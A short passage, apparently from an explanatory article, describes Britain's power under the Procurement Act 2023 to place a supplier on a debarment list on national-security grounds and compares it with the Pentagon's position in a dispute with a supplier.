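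Britain has a wider power under the Procurement Act 2023, which lets a minister put a supplier on a central debarment list if it threatens national security. The supplier can appeal to a court. A British government in Hegseth's position could therefore try to shut a company out of many public contracts at once. Any European ministry could also decline a supplier's terms and buy from someone else, as Lin said the Pentagon was always free to do.
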